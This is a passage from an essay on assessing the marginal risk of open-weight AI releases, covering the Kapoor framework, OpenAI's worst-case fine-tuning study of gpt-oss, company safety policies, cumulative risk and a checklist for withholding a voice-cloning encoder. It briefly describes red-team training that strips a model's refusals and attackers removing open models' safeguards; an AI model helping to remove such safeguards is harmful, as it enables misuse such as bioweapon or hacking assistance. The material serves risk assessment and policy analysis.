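The factor (1 − s) is a simple version of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it. An analyst should name the threat and who is likely to carry it out, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, including one on voice-cloning scams, against these steps and found six incomplete.

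Marginal risk can be large. People had used Photoshop for years to make fake sexual images of real people, but Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image generators made the problem considerably worse. Users can fine-tune such a generator to depict a particular person, and others can use the fine-tuned version without any skill. Many of the generators run on a phone or laptop, so it is too late to keep them from spreading, but websites can still remove versions tailored for this purpose.

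In February 2024, "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws. That was long before Mythos Preview or GLM-5.3, so a sound assessment can become outdated within a couple of years.

The result also depends on whether an analyst compares an open release with the tools people already have or with the same model offered as a paid service. The second comparison would normally favour the service, because its owner can ban abusers. But that advantage is small if the service checks as little as most of those that Consumer Reports tested.

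Kapoor and colleagues say that their steps are not a rule for deciding whether to release a model. The steps do not include weighing the benefits against the risk or counting what the public loses when a developer withholds a model, and they cannot cover kinds of misuse that nobody has foreseen.

### How developers use replacements in their own rules

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, on 5 August 2025, partly on the basis of a comparison with existing open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that an attacker could not train the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger in biology or cybersecurity, and that releasing it would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

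To test this, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing. They trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles. They compared the biology version with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

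The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the rest. It was generally the best of the open models, and on outside tests it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528. Without the extra training, gpt-oss was usually matched or nearly matched by another open model. No version beat o3 in cybersecurity.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so those models could probably have scored higher, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. In biology, however, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from the public version by evading its safeguards. If those safeguards are hard to evade, gpt-oss added more than this comparison implies, because people had less help available to begin with.

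OpenAI could also judge gpt-oss against more advanced closed models. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers), notes that gpt-oss was behind OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out two days later. Brooks also observes that developers understand the risks of models behind the frontier increasingly well, while the most advanced models may bring unfamiliar risks. Releasing open models some months behind closed ones therefore lets developers learn from the closed ones first.

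METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a dozen company frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger protections. Several, including the 2025 versions from three companies, call for some comparison with existing tools or with competitors.

| Company | How it judges added risk | What happens if a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" means significantly increasing existing routes to severe harm | May adjust its requirements, after confirming that the risk has changed and saying so publicly |
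| Anthropic | Biological threshold asks whether a model significantly helps people with basic training, compared with tools such as web search | May lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones, while acknowledging the overall risk |
| Meta | "Critical" requires that the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | No separate clause, but a rival's model can make Meta's no longer unique |

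Companies revise these documents often, so the wording may have changed since. The differences determine whether other AI models count as existing tools. Under Meta's test, a dangerous model from one rival could make every later model acceptable. Anthropic's comparison with web search would produce the same result no matter how many dangerous models other companies had released, though its clause on rivals could still let Anthropic reduce its protections.

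The Centre for the Governance of AI warns about such clauses in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Matching a careless rival adds risk except under certain conditions. For instance, the danger of bad medical advice grows with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to it. One company lowering its protections could also lead many others to lower theirs at once.

Tse and colleagues base the level of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. Releases that exceed those models would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while releases well below them would need only lighter checks. They recommend full release if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, staged or restricted release if it is tolerable with protections, and no release if the model crosses a "red line". They would set lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones because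 attackers can remove an open model's safeguards.

### Small increases that add up

Judging each release only against the last one can let total risk grow a great deal. If a rule permits any release that adds no more than 5 per cent to current harm, 20 releases in a row could pass and together raise harm to about 2.65 times its original level (1.05²⁰).

Open voice cloners improved in much this way between TorToise and ZONOS3-Mini. Each new model looks like a modest improvement on its predecessors, but the last one runs on a phone and is far more convenient for an impersonator than the first.

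Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level "even without any clear step change improvements".

One remedy is to keep a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. A fixed baseline would show the total increase in risk, but the twentieth developer would be blamed for harm that the first 19 had already made possible and that it could not prevent by withholding its own model.

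The latest tools are therefore the right baseline for estimating what one more release changes, while the fixed baseline is better for deciding how much society should spend on defences or whether developers need a common limit. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* makes a harsher criticism. It describes a biology laboratory so careless that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of causing a pandemic, and argues that discovering a second, equally careless laboratory would not excuse the first. That is correct, but a marginal calculation leads to the same conclusion. The second laboratory raises the combined monthly risk to 1.99 per cent, so closing the first would still remove 0.99 percentage points. Marginal risk excuses a release only when the harms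 overlap, as when a fraudster would make the same call with another voice cloner. The analogy is a good warning against assuming overlap without checking.

### How one developer's restraint affects the others

A developer may reasonably say that someone else will publish a similar model anyway. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined that argument in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), a paper on whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. One factor is whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway. Publishing helps them most if they are skilled enough to use a method but not to discover it themselves.

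The safety value of withholding also depends on how easily defenders can act on what they learn. Publishing a software flaw often leads to its repair, and the company can send every user a patch. No similar fix exists for employees who believe a faked call from the chief executive, so computer security's practice of publishing flaws may work poorly for voice cloning.

When a developer argues that others will publish anyway, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. The simple model shows why. Suppose one developer withholds a model and three others could release an equivalent after 8, 10 and 20 months, so the lag is 8 months. If only the first of the three holds back, the lag grows to 10 months. If only the second does, it stays at 8. If both do, it grows to 20. Each of these two developers can truthfully say that its own restraint achieves little,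 even though together they could delay the capability by another year.

When one developer withholds a model, others may follow its example. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons four months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, though Anthropic's decision may not have influenced it. Withholding can also provoke others to release a replacement, as Plachtaa's team did in response to Microsoft.

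Companies also compete for customers. Adler points out that a developer that delays a release for careful testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and that competitors don't have to follow its example unless the law requires it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models within weeks of a comparable model that had undergone safety evaluations, without presenting similar evaluations of their own. The lag depends largely on the least cautious developer able to build a replacement, so a promise of restraint is more valuable when it comes from the developer that would otherwise have released first.

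### What to record before withholding a part

An open-weight developer can make most of these estimates before the release. Writing them down would let others check the reasoning and make it harder to later present a commercial decision as a safety measure. The example in the table is an open speech model released without its encoder.

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Existing replacements | Open models and paid services that already clone voices, with their sample lengths, languages and scores on the same tests |
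| Expected lag | One estimate for rebuilding the encoder and one for a rival model of equal quality, each with a range; the shorter is the lag |
| Who will prepare | Named banks, telephone companies or detector makers, what each has agreed to do and how long it will take |
| Review date | A date before the expected lag ends, and the events that would bring it forward |

The first item is the easiest to check and may be enough to decide the question. In March 2026, Mistral could have listed Qwen3-TTS under that item, and would then have had to explain what withholding the encoder was meant to prevent. Listing models by language might reveal exceptions, such as a language in which no open model can clone a voice convincingly.

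The developer should estimate the lag before anyone starts rebuilding the withheld part, and publish the result even if the estimate proves badly wrong. Nobody knows yet whether developers can predict these lags well.

The third item is the easiest to leave vague. General advice, such as OpenAI's advice to banks, does not commit anyone to act. Detector makers would also need samples of cloned speech, which only the developer can supply while the encoder is private. If no organisation has agreed to do anything, the developer should count only the harm avoided during the lag.

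The review date matters because the case for withholding weakens as other models improve. Once an equally good open voice cloner exists, withholding the encoder inconveniences legitimate users and prevents almost no misuse. The developer should then release it or state a different reason for withholding it, such as income from a paid service.
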